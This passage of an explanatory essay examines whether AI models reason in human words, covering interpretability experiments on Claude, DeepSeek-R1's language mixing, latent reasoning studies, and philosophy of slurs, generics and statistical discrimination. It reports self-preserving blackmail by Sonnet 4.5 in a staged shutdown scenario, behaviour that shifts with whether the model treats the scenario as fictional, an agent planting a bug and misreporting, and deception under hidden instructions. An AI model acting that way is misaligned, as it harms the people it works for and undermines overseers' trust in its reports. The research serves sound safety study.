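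In another experiment, removing words changed what the model decided to do. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant in a staged scenario and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The intact model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed about thirty such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In the other 167 runs it often gave ethical reasons for not doing so, so treating the scenario as a test explains only part of its good behaviour. But the category "fictional" influenced the model's choice even though the instructions never used it.

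### Training only what the model would say if interrupted

If reasoning depends on words the model could say, training it to say different things should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tried a method based on this idea, counterfactual reflection training, on Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through each of ten thousand tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get good answers, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task.

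They then deleted the principles and trained the model to write the reflection given only the task and the question. Training rewarded nothing else, so the model never practised a better way of doing the task. Afterwards, they tested the model without interrupting it.

One test used 27 long records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model had to write a brief progress report. The other consisted of 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to win more business. Another language model scored the answers from 0, for admitting the truth, to 1, for full deception. The researchers also repeated both tests after removing word directions to do with ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", that the training had made more active:

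| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the words reduced the gap between the trained and untrained models from 0.18 to 0.03, so these words accounted for most of the improvement. In the role-plays, removing them reduced the gap only from 0.33 to 0.25, because the untrained model also became more deceptive. About three quarters of the improvement in the role-plays must have come from something else, possibly words that weren't on the researchers' list.

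This is close to the container test described earlier, which would train a model to call things "heavy" or "warm" and then look for changes in its other decisions. But the reflections taught principles and reasons, which give a model much more to work with than a new way of sorting containers. Both tests also scored what the model told someone, so a defender of the interface view could say that training one kind of speech had improved another without affecting how the model solves problems. I think the swaps are better evidence about reasoning, because the number of legs on an ant doesn't depend on how one chooses to speak.

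The baseline was also the model before training. Comparison with a copy trained on equally long reflections about a non-ethical topic, such as writing tidy code, would show how much of the improvement came from the ethical content and how much from practice at stopping to reflect.

### Reasoning that the lens would miss

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it can't display an idea that has no token of its own. For example, "blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". If part of a model's reasoning had no connection with words, the lens would show either nothing or a few misleading nearby tokens.

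The experiment that swapped the remainder partly answers this worry, because what lay outside the J-space had little effect of its own. But every question in the experiment had a middle step that the researchers could name, such as "China". The result shows that a model relies mainly on the word when there is one, and is much less informative about steps with no name, such as recognising the patients who look stable but get worse within six hours.

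The number swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because its directions for them don't match the number tokens. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet say which.

They extended the method to longer words by recording the model's activations just before each of about 12,700 common words appeared. With this version, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" couldn't do this. So some reasoning that looks wordless through the original lens may involve words that are too long for that lens to show. But the extended method still finds only things that have names.

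The lens may also have missed something in a real conversation. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. A different method, which translates activations into sentences, suggested that the model had assumed from the start that the user was a Russian speaker. The lens showed nothing Russian before the word "vodka". The other method could be wrong, since its output is sometimes made up, but the lens alone would have given no reason to investigate.

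### Whether the word means what people mean by it

The lens labels a direction with the word that the direction makes the model more likely to say. The model may not apply that word to the same things people do, or draw the same conclusions from it. Gemma, for example, uses "lack" as a request for brevity, which is far from the word's ordinary meaning.

The swaps test part of this. When "China" replaced "France", the model gave the capital, language and continent that a person would expect, so it uses the "China" direction in these inferences much as we use the word. The evidence is weaker for months and animals, where most swaps failed.

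The swaps don't test where a category ends. They used a spider and an ant, which are clear cases, and didn't check whether the model's "spider" includes harvestmen, which have eight legs but aren't spiders. Similarly, a model could use "urgent" throughout its reasoning and still apply it to the wrong patients.

A single word in the lens can be vague, too. After the model had read just "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a list of eight animals, it was full of animal words, including some that weren't on the list. A group of words may therefore stand for one broader idea rather than several separate thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache make this point about the estimate that the J-space holds around 25 active words at once. With lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

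Another experiment suggests that reasoning in words may lose information before the model produces any output. The researchers blended the input for two country names in different proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions fairly smoothly. From about the layer where the J-space begins, they settled near one country or the other, even when the proportions were nearly equal. If a model treated "urgent" this way, it might reason about a patient at 51% much as it would about one at 99%.

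That may not happen with urgency, because countries are separate and ordinary text never contains a blend of two. Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude's representations of emotion vary continuously in strength. A similar experiment with a graded category, such as age or risk, would be more informative for anyone who wants to use these systems in a hospital.

### Checks by people outside Anthropic

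Gurnee and colleagues work for Anthropic, whose models they studied, and outsiders can't repeat the swaps on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Anthropic did release code that works on open models, and it invited commentaries from several experts. Dehaene and Naccache wrote one after several exchanges with the researchers, who added some analyses partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but they didn't rerun the experiments, and they aren't entirely neutral because they helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the research.

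*J-Space* reports an independent check of the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For the sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens's top word was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of 34, and "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. The logit lens, an older and simpler method that applies the model's final step directly to earlier activations, showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the Jacobian lens can find an unspoken step earlier, and that such steps aren't peculiar to Claude. However, the check covers only one example, and it reproduces the reading of the word but not the swap that would show whether Gemma used it.

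Earlier research supports the basic idea of the swaps. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li and co-workers had used the logit lens to find the unspoken step in questions of this kind, and had redirected the answers by changing that step. The larger claim that a small set of word directions has a special role across many sorts of reasoning still needs independent testing.

### Where the words come from

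A model that has only learned to predict text, with no training as an assistant, already has a J-space. Learning to predict human writing is therefore enough to put human words into its reasoning, before it has to talk to users.

Training as an assistant changes which words become active, and when. In one example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. While the assistant model was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same point, the model without assistant training showed "pain", "now" and "feels". In similar examples, the model without this training gave much the same reply as the assistant model, but usually didn't represent the danger in words until it began to answer. This fits the idea that a system trained to advise people starts sorting a message into the categories it needs for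 the advice while still reading it.

The words need not be in the user's language. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" before the model answered in Chinese. When they replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The model still had to translate at the end, as the interface view predicts, but from one human language into another.

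Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have this role because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient for the model to pass results between layers in a format close to its vocabulary. They predict that models able to generate images might develop a visual counterpart. On this account, a program that learned to set the water pressure in a hospital's pipes, and never had to write anything, would have little need to reason in words.

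## Does reasoning drift from human words when no one has to read it?

If an AI uses human categories only to help its listeners, those categories should fade from its reasoning when nobody has to read it. Developers can test this by scoring only a model's answers during training, not its chain of thought. The model still reads its own chain of thought, so it can abandon human words only if it can still use what it has written.

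### Training on answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training of this kind by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The developers started from a model that had only learned to predict text. The new model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each maths, coding or logic problem. It earned points for a correct answer and for marking where its reasoning began and ended, and nothing depended on how the reasoning was worded. Each attempt's effect on training came from its "advantage":

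advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores.

For example, if four attempts score 1 and the other twelve score 0, each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training also reinforces words that appeared in a successful attempt but contributed nothing to it.

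R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began mixing English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For its successor, R1, the developers added a reward for consistency:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

A smaller model with 7 billion parameters, trained without this reward, mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, its accuracy in maths was about the same, and its accuracy in coding was slightly lower.

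Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, give percentage scores for the full-sized models at several stages:

| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
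| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the losses in the second column to the small number of examples, and coding improved at the same stage, so the losses are weak evidence that readability hurts performance. The final model still scored below R1-Zero on the olympiad and the science questions, but too much else changed during training to blame the language reward. The test on the smaller model is better evidence, and there the reward lowered performance only slightly.

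### Why a model switches languages

A model that switches from Chinese to English is still using human words. To study why a model might switch, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 maths problems in both languages in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. QwQ-32B-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers, switched languages at least once on 77.4% of the Chinese problems. A related model that had only learned to predict text did so on 14.8%, and one with ordinary assistant training on 8.8%. QwQ almost never switched when the problem was in English.

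Some switches from Chinese to English gave the model a better label. When a Chinese solution reached a division by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined". One Chinese alternative can also mean "meaningless", and the other can suggest that nobody has defined the thing yet. Both take two tokens, while "undefined" takes one. Other switches look less useful. When the model was stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English and often still failed to solve the problem.

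To test whether switching languages helped, Li and colleagues prevented the model from writing English words when the problem was in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Blocking a word the model was about to write could lower accuracy even if the switch wasn't useful. But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

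They then examined another model at several points in its training. It mixed languages more as reinforcement learning went on, and its attempts that mixed languages did better than those in a single language. This suggests that mixing spread at least partly because it helped, and that having no human reader only made it possible.

One of Li and colleagues' results conflicts with DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although only R1 had been rewarded for language consistency. They suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token, which DeepSeek may not have done. Even so, less than 1% of R1-Zero's tokens were in the other language. After 10,400 training steps with no reward for readable reasoning, it still wrote mostly in the language of the question.

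DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a small penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, which would have slowed any drift in its vocabulary. But every 400 steps the developers replaced that earlier version with the latest one, so small changes could still accumulate.

### Odd words and unreadable passages

Reasoning could also drift by keeping human words but changing what they mean. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI reported that chains of thought from OpenAI's o3 used familiar words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in unfamiliar ways. It isn't possible to tell from the vocabulary alone whether such a word stands for a category that people lack, like the new words Hewitt and colleagues trained into Gemma, or is a habit that training reinforced because the word kept appearing in successful attempts.

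A paper by Jose (2025) reported that reasoning models sometimes write passages nobody can follow. Jose gave R1 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o rate how illegible the reasoning was. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the blogger nostalgebraist, repeats the test with R1 running on a different company's servers:

| | Original host | New host |
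|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Most of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a faulty copy of the model. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the original answers were also wrong more often, at 78% compared with 48% from the new host. Jose accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims.

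Jose also pointed out that an illegible passage could be worse than a clear one and still better than nothing. Nostalgebraist agreed but had not tested this. One test would be to cut off the reasoning where it becomes illegible and see whether accuracy falls. Another would be to replace the illegible passage with a plain one. If cutting the passage lowered accuracy but replacing it didn't, the passage would contain useful information that ordinary words could also express. There would be evidence that the reasoning had departed from human language only if both changes lowered accuracy.

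*exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, another LessWrong post, suggests that studies' results may differ because models learn in stages. Gibberish would first appear by accident, and later training would teach the model to use it. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because an advantage applies to a whole attempt, including any gibberish in it. Jose's R1 results are now poor evidence even for the first stage.

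### Passing vectors instead of words

A model writing a chain of thought must choose a token at every step. In latent reasoning, the model skips that choice and feeds its last layer's activations, a vector of numbers, directly back in as the next input. GPT-2 Small, which many of these studies use, has about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 16 bits. The vector has 768 numbers and can convey far more. If words were useful only for communicating with others, they should disappear first in latent reasoning.

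However, researchers usually train such models on written solutions. One method, Coconut, starts with a model that writes every step and gradually replaces the steps with vectors until no written steps are left. Another, CODI, trains a model to reason in vectors alongside one that writes its steps, and aligns their activations at a key token before the answer.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried both methods with GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each model had six reasoning vectors. The researchers first tested whether the vectors mattered by making the models answer early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answers without any vectors. They needed some of the vectors for school arithmetic, so the researchers looked for readable steps only there.

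In one problem, the model had to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the model's final step to each vector and looked at the ten most probable tokens. The top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the three expected calculations. A program then worked backwards from the answer through each problem, checking that the result of every calculation appeared and that the numbers used in it came earlier or were in the question.

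The program found a complete expected solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the method and model, and in 24% to 36% of those answered wrongly. To check that the ten tokens weren't broad enough to match any solution, it also looked for five solutions from other problems, and found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time.

The high figures rely on counting numbers from the question as part of a step. If those numbers aren't counted, the top figure falls from 93% to 65%, and the other three fall to between 8% and 17%. Most of these models showed the results of steps but not everything that went into them. Signs such as "+" and "×" rarely appeared.

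Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question to see whether the decoded results changed to match. For the most readable model, they could confirm a full solution in 93% of correct cases if at least one of three changes had to work for each step, and in 67% if all three had to. This shows that the number decoded from a vector depends on the question in the expected way, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the model uses that number to reach its answer.

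Arithmetic is also weak evidence about categories, because almost any method of adding up the time would pass through 30 and 40, even one a machine developed by itself. There is no similar reason to expect every method of judging a patient's condition to pass through "urgent".

### Readable numbers in models that reason differently

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared latent reasoning models with similar models that lacked some of the supposed components of latent reasoning. One comparison model followed Coconut's training schedule but received fixed filler tokens where Coconut received vectors. It could still calculate at those positions, but it couldn't feed its results back as new inputs.

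The filler model showed correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI did. So readable numbers don't show that a model reasons by passing them along in vectors. Aswal and colleagues then tested how much the models needed the extra positions by removing them:

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Without the extra positions |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
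| Filler tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with a disrupted schedule | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut depended heavily on its vectors, while the filler model lost little even though its numbers were readable. The model in the last row improved without its vectors. Its disrupted training schedule mixed different stages, so it may still have been able to write out its steps.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that vectors should count as hidden computation rather than hidden explanation. This weakens the claim that a decoded solution is the one the model followed, but not the broader idea that networks store intermediate results in a form close to words. If anything, finding readable numbers in more kinds of model suggests that such storage is widespread. But those models had all been trained on written solutions. The original GPT-2 showed almost no correct intermediate results, though it solved only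 1.4% of the problems, so few would be expected.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 8 billion parameters. A simple linear conversion turned a model's latent vectors into close approximations of the activations that go with written steps, which they take as evidence that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning. But most answers didn't depend on that information. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers, and inserting the vectors from a different problem changed only 2.5%, while inserting a written chain of thought from a different problem changed 95%.

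Developers can also make readability part of the training. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer from its latent vectors and, separately, to turn those vectors back into written steps without seeing the question. They report good accuracy with fewer tokens than written reasoning. If such a model's vectors are easy to put into words, the training explains why, so the result tells us little about how models would reason when no one has to read their reasoning.

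### Why the words persist

Models might keep human words because they start with them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally, and a model trained on human text will rarely try an entirely new vocabulary. A new private word is also useless until the model has learned both when to write it and how to read it. Established conventions are similarly hard to replace, though here the convention is between earlier and later steps of one model's work.

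The words might also persist because they are useful. The language-mixing experiments support this, since the model gained accuracy by choosing among human words. So do the swaps in the J-space, where changing a word changed the answer. But human words may be useful to a model only because it learned to reason from human text. Similarly, someone who grew up with Roman numerals would calculate better with them than with an unfamiliar system, even if the other system was better for arithmetic.

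Finally, developers often encourage readability directly, as with R1's language reward, or indirectly, by training on written solutions. This can reduce drift, but R1-Zero's reasoning stayed mostly in ordinary language without a reward for it, so these methods can't fully explain why reasoning stays readable, at least for a training run of that length.

The evidence so far suggests that human words do more than help listeners understand. It doesn't show that human categories are the best ones for reasoning, because training on human text could by itself explain most of the evidence.

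An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving models a different starting vocabulary. Developers could take a large set of simple texts and replace the category words with invented ones that cut across human categories. "Bol", for example, might cover half of all fruit and half of all tools. Names of particular things, such as "apple" and "hammer", would stay the same. The developers would then train one small model from scratch on the original texts and another on the altered ones.

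Both models would then practise problems about how things behave, such as which items in a delivery will rot, with rewards for correct answers only and no penalty for moving away from earlier versions. "Fruit" would help with such problems and "bol" would not. The explanations predict different changes in the chains of thought:

| Why human words persist | Model that starts with "fruit" | Model that starts with "bol" |
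|---|---|---|
| Models keep what they start with | Keeps "fruit" | Keeps "bol" |
| Human categories are useful | Keeps "fruit" | Shifts "bol" towards fruit alone, or finds another way to separate fruit from tools |
| Developers reward readability | Drifts away from "fruit" | Drifts in no particular direction |

The second model might keep "bol" only because it never tried anything better. To guard against this, the developers could include a few attempts that used "bol" for fruit alone and see whether training made that use more common. They should also run several kinds of problem, including some where human categories suit the task poorly. If the first model replaced "fruit" with a more useful grouping on those problems, that would mean it kept human categories only where they suited the task.

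## Does using a social label commit the speaker to a stereotype?

An AI that reasons in human words may pick up the conclusions people draw from them. "Elderly" gives a nurse a rough idea of a patient's age, but some people who hear it also expect deafness and confusion. Philosophers have debated whether a speaker who uses such a word has to accept those conclusions, mostly using a slur as the example.

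### The case of "Boche"

"Boche" is an old French insult for a German. The philosopher Michael Dummett used it to illustrate the inferential view of meaning, on which a word's meaning includes what one may conclude from it. Mark McCullagh sets out the debate in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*. In Dummett's account, a speaker may call someone a Boche if he is German, and may then conclude that he is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. Paul Boghossian turns this into two rules of inference, one from "x is German" to "x is Boche" and the other from "x is Boche" to "x is cruel". Together they let a speaker conclude that a man is cruel because he is German, without any evidence about how Germans behave.

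Robert Brandom argues that someone who rejects the inference from being German to being cruel can't use the word "Boche" and simply deny the stereotype. Denying that there are any Boche would mean denying that there are any Germans, and saying that there are Boche who aren't cruel would contradict what the word already implies. The speaker can therefore only refuse to use the word. Brandom applies this to every concept that embodies an inference one doesn't accept, whether or not the concept is insulting.

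A nurse can say "she's elderly and sharper than I am" without contradicting herself or misusing English. If confusion were part of the meaning of "elderly", she couldn't, and no AI could use the word without endorsing the stereotype. By contrast, someone who says "she's legally an adult, but she's too young to sign a binding contract" seems not to know what legal adulthood is. The ability to sign contracts seems to be part of what the legal label means, while confusion is only something many people infer from "elderly". Inferentialists need a way to tell these two kinds of inference apart, and some cases will be unclear, but their view doesn't make every common association part of a word's meaning.

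Timothy Williamson thinks the view fails even for "Boche". Neither he nor Boghossian is willing to reason by Boghossian's rules, yet both understand the word, which is why they find it offensive. Williamson adds that understanding a word is presumably enough to have the concept it expresses, so having the concept can't require a willingness to draw the inference. Recanati disputes that last step, arguing that some concepts depend on context.

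Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, proposes separating what makes a sentence true from its tone. On this account, "Boche" applies to the same people as "German", and the contempt it expresses is a conventional implicature, something a word conveys without affecting whether the sentence is true. For example, "She is poor but honest" is true if she is both, although "but" suggests that poor people usually aren't honest. Similarly, "Klaus is a Boche" is true if Klaus is German, although it is a vile thing to say.

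McCullagh thinks Brandom's view can survive the objection. Someone who reports that John thinks Klaus is a Boche uses the concept to specify John's thought, not to describe Klaus. Williamson's examples of understanding all involve uses of this sort. Describing Klaus himself as a Boche could still require accepting the inference to cruelty. Mühlebach (2021) also defends the inferential approach against four standard objections in *Neopragmatist Inferentialism and the Meaning of Derogatory Terms*.

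McCullagh's distinction is useful whichever theory is right. A program that moderates a forum has to recognize what its users mean by "Boche", but it can report that a message calls someone a Boche without calling anyone that itself. But programs have to use some ordinary social labels directly. A triage program, for example, needs a patient's actual age, not a report of how old someone thinks she is.

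### Classifying, counting and generalising

Classifying a patient as over eighty doesn't commit a program to any claim about how often such patients are confused, and stating how often doesn't commit it to the generic "old people are confused". A generic is a general statement about a kind that has no "all", "most" or number in it. Suppose that 300 of the last 1,000 patients over eighty arrived at a hospital confused. The classification "she is over eighty" is false only if the patient is younger, and the frequency "30% of our patients over eighty arrived confused" is false if somebody miscounted. It is hard to say what count would make the generic false.

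Sarah-Jane Leslie has explained why people accept generics that have many exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although no male duck does. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true although very few do, while "books are paperbacks" sounds false even if most books are. In her account, generics express a basic way of generalising that doesn't depend on counting. People generalise this way about properties that are characteristic of a kind, such as how ducks reproduce. They also generalise from very few cases when a property is dangerous, provided they think the members of the kind share an underlying nature that explains it. They assume such a nature in mosquitoes but not in flying things, so they are much less willing to say that flying things carry the virus.

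If people already think of a group as a natural kind, a few violent members may be enough for them to accept the generic statement that the group is violent. This is a bad way to reason about groups of people. Those who hear the statement may then take it to mean more than the speaker's evidence supported. In experiments with invented animals, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) found that people often accepted a generic when only some of the animals had the property, but people who were told the generic assumed that nearly all of them had it.

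### What generics add to a conversation

Haslanger (2010), in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, denies that women are more submissive than men, though she grants that the facts can seem to support the claim. She objects mainly to what the claim implies about the cause. She argues that asserting a generic like this ordinarily permits listeners to infer that the fact holds because of something about women specifically. If women defer to men because they lose their jobs when they don't, the claim may be accurate about how often women defer but still imply a false explanation.

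The common ground of a conversation is what everyone in it takes for granted. Haslanger (2014), in *The normal, the natural and the good*, holds that it includes essentialist assumptions by default, which treat members of a group as sharing a deep nature that makes them what they are. A listener who doesn't object to "women are submissive" may therefore add to the common ground the unstated assumption that submissiveness is part of women's nature. To remove that assumption, the listener has to challenge the explanation for submissiveness rather than how common it is, for instance by asking what happens to women who aren't submissive.

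Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) tested whether generics can create essentialist beliefs about an unfamiliar group. As *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015) describes, they showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of "Zarpies", an invented group that matched no familiar one because its members differed in race, sex and age. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others saw the same pictures but heard sentences about individuals, such as "this Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Both the children and the adults held stronger essentialist beliefs after hearing generics, for example that a child born to Zarpies would grow up with Zarpie traits even in another family. In a third study, parents who had been led to think of Zarpies as a distinct kind of people used more generics when they talked about Zarpies with their children. Parents could therefore pass such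 beliefs to their children through ordinary conversation.

The people who heard about "this Zarpie" had also learned a label for the group, so the difference between the two sets of participants must have come from the generics and not from the label alone. However, the experiment can't show that labels are harmless, because participants had no earlier experience with the word "Zarpie", while people who hear "elderly" have already heard many generics about old people.

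Generics about social groups can also be true and useful. Katherine Ritchie defends some as ways to describe injustice. "Women are underpaid" is a generic, but most listeners will look for the cause in what employers do.

### How visible groups settle who does what

Even if everyone stopped asserting generics, people would still have a reason to notice one another's gender or age. In lecture slides, O'Connor (2025) lists gender and age among the categories that most shape how people treat one another in every society, and says that race, class, caste and religion commonly do too. In *The Origins of Unfairness*, O'Connor uses game theory to study how such categories help people coordinate and divide resources.

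In Lewis's lantern game, the players need matching policies. In other problems they need to do different things. Suppose two strangers have to carry a stretcher, and one must give directions while the other follows them. If both try to lead, or both wait for instructions, they get nowhere. The leader gets more of the credit, so the payoffs, in invented points, are:

| | Partner leads | Partner follows |
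|---|---|---|
| **You lead** | 0 for both | 3 for you, 2 for your partner |
| **You follow** | 2 for you, 3 for your partner | 0 for both |

If the strangers can't talk and nothing distinguishes them, the best stable arrangement is for each person to lead 60% of the time. Leading then earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points on average, and following earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so nobody gains by changing. But the pair succeeds only 48% of the time.

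Half the population now wears red badges and the other half wears blue. If Blues lead and Reds follow whenever the two meet, mixed pairs always succeed. Blues get 3 points and Reds get 2, both more than the 1.2 they averaged without badges. The badges don't settle who leads when two people of the same colour meet, so those pairs still average 1.2 points each. If people meet at random, a Blue averages 2.1 points and a Red 1.6.

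The badge works like the forty-first measurement in Davis's example, because both partners can see it. It doesn't have to be related to the task, so Blues needn't be better at leading, and the opposite rule would work equally well. Once the rule is in place, a Red who tries to lead a Blue gets nothing instead of 2 points, so even Reds who know the rule is arbitrary do best by following it. Reds would do better if mixed pairs tossed a coin, averaging 2.5 points in those pairs, but both partners would have to stop to toss one and accept the result, whereas the badges are already visible.

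Gender can serve as the badge. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, roles that suit typical physical differences tend to evolve where those differences make a division of labour easier, but they don't have to. The division is a convention in that sense, but it can still give one group more power, which affects how people share things later.

O'Connor uses the Nash demand game, in which two people each ask for part of a resource and both get nothing if they ask for too much in total. Suppose they are dividing ten units and can each ask for 4, 5 or 6. If people wear red or blue badges, Blues can ask for 6 from Reds and 5 from other Blues. A Red who asks a Blue for 5 then gets nothing, so she asks for 4. Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues say in *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games* that social categories allow unequal outcomes that can't arise in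 models without them. They also point out that earlier models usually assume categories are fixed and visible to everyone. Real people sometimes hide or change their group membership, so these conventions may be less stable than the badge example suggests.

Power matters because it changes what people get when bargaining fails. Suppose some Reds ask for 4 and the rest ask for 5. A Blue who asks for 5 always gets it, while a Blue who asks for 6 gets it only from Reds who ask for 4. If Blues get nothing when bargaining fails, asking for 6 is better on average only if more than 83% of Reds ask for 4. If Blues have 3 units to fall back on, the threshold falls to 67%. An advantage from one convention can therefore make another unfair convention easier to establish.

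These models show how social labels can predict behaviour without revealing anything about people's natures. Someone who watched the stretcher-carriers would find that Blues led 80% of the time and Reds 30%. But two Reds working together each lead 60% of the time, so it would be wrong to conclude that Reds are followers. An AI would need the colours to predict who would lead, but it could use them without believing that Reds are submissive.

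### Discrimination from too few categories

O'Connor's groups end up unequal because their members adjust to one another. Fryer and Jackson's *Categorical Cognition* (2003) shows how one employer can treat workers unequally just by storing memories in too few categories. In the paper's example, she has dealt with 90 white workers and 10 black workers. Half of each group is highly skilled, and she can see who is skilled. That makes four types of worker, but she can keep only three categories.

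Fryer and Jackson assume that she groups workers so that those in each category are as similar as possible. They count a difference in race as 1 and a difference in skill as 1, then add up how far every worker is from the average of his or her category. Three of the possible groupings compare as follows:

| The employer's three categories | Total distance |
|---|---|
| Skilled white, unskilled white, all black workers | 5 |
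| Skilled white, skilled black, all unskilled workers | 9 |
| Skilled black, unskilled black, all white workers | 45 |

In the best of all the possible groupings, the employer remembers white workers by skill and black workers only by race. The ten black workers are each half a point from their category's average skill, for a total of 5, and the white workers fit their categories exactly. When the employer meets a skilled black applicant, she thinks of her average black worker, who is halfway between skilled and unskilled, and may offer the applicant too little or not hire them. Unskilled black applicants benefit from the same mistake. But if employers don't reward black workers fully for their skills, those workers have less reason to acquire them, and over time the group may become less skilled on average.

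The employer in Fryer and Jackson's example bears black workers no ill will, unlike employers in Gary Becker's theory, who dislike dealing with a group. In Kenneth Arrow's theory, employers can't see how much workers have invested in their skills. They expect less of one group and set it a higher standard, so its members invest less. That could happen to a majority as easily as to a minority. In Fryer and Jackson's example, the smaller group loses out because failing to tell its members apart adds less to the total error.

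The result depends, however, on how much weight the employer gives race. If she gave it less than about 56% of the weshe gave skill, the second grouping would have a total distance below 5, and she would put unskilled workers together whatever their race. Fryer and Jackson suggest that people keep track of race because it is easy to see and they use the same memories for many purposes. That is plausible, but it means the model explains discrimination without hostility only by assuming that employers pay attention to race. Fryer and Jackson also note that the pattern can change with the number of workers in each group, for example if skilled black workers outnumber unskilled white ones.

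A fourth category would solve the problem, because the employer could still use the word "black" but would remember skilled and unskilled black workers separately. In this example, the harm comes from using the racial label in place of information about skill that the employer already has.

### Inferring from the group to the person

People generally make better predictions when they use relevant group frequencies. Heart attacks, for example, are far more common at eighty than at twenty, and a doctor who ignored this to avoid stereotyping would put older patients at risk. The philosopher Tamar Gendler has argued that people in a racially unequal society therefore face a dilemma, because they must either ignore some relevant frequencies or absorb associations that they reject.

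Gendler discusses an incident from 1995, when the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Suppose, in her favor, that 95% of the Black men in the building worked there. Before she saw Franklin, it would then have been reasonable to guess that he was an attendant. But Franklin recalled that the attendants all wore uniforms, and he didn't. Even if one attendant in a hundred had been out of uniform, his clothes would have lowered the probability that he was an attendant from 95% to 16%. On these numbers, the woman's mistake was to rely on his group when his clothes were better evidence.

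Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the evidence supports it and nobody acts on it. Basu also argues that the moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs, a position known as moral encroachment. On this view, a 95% probability might be enough to justify believing that it will rain but not that a Black guest is an attendant.

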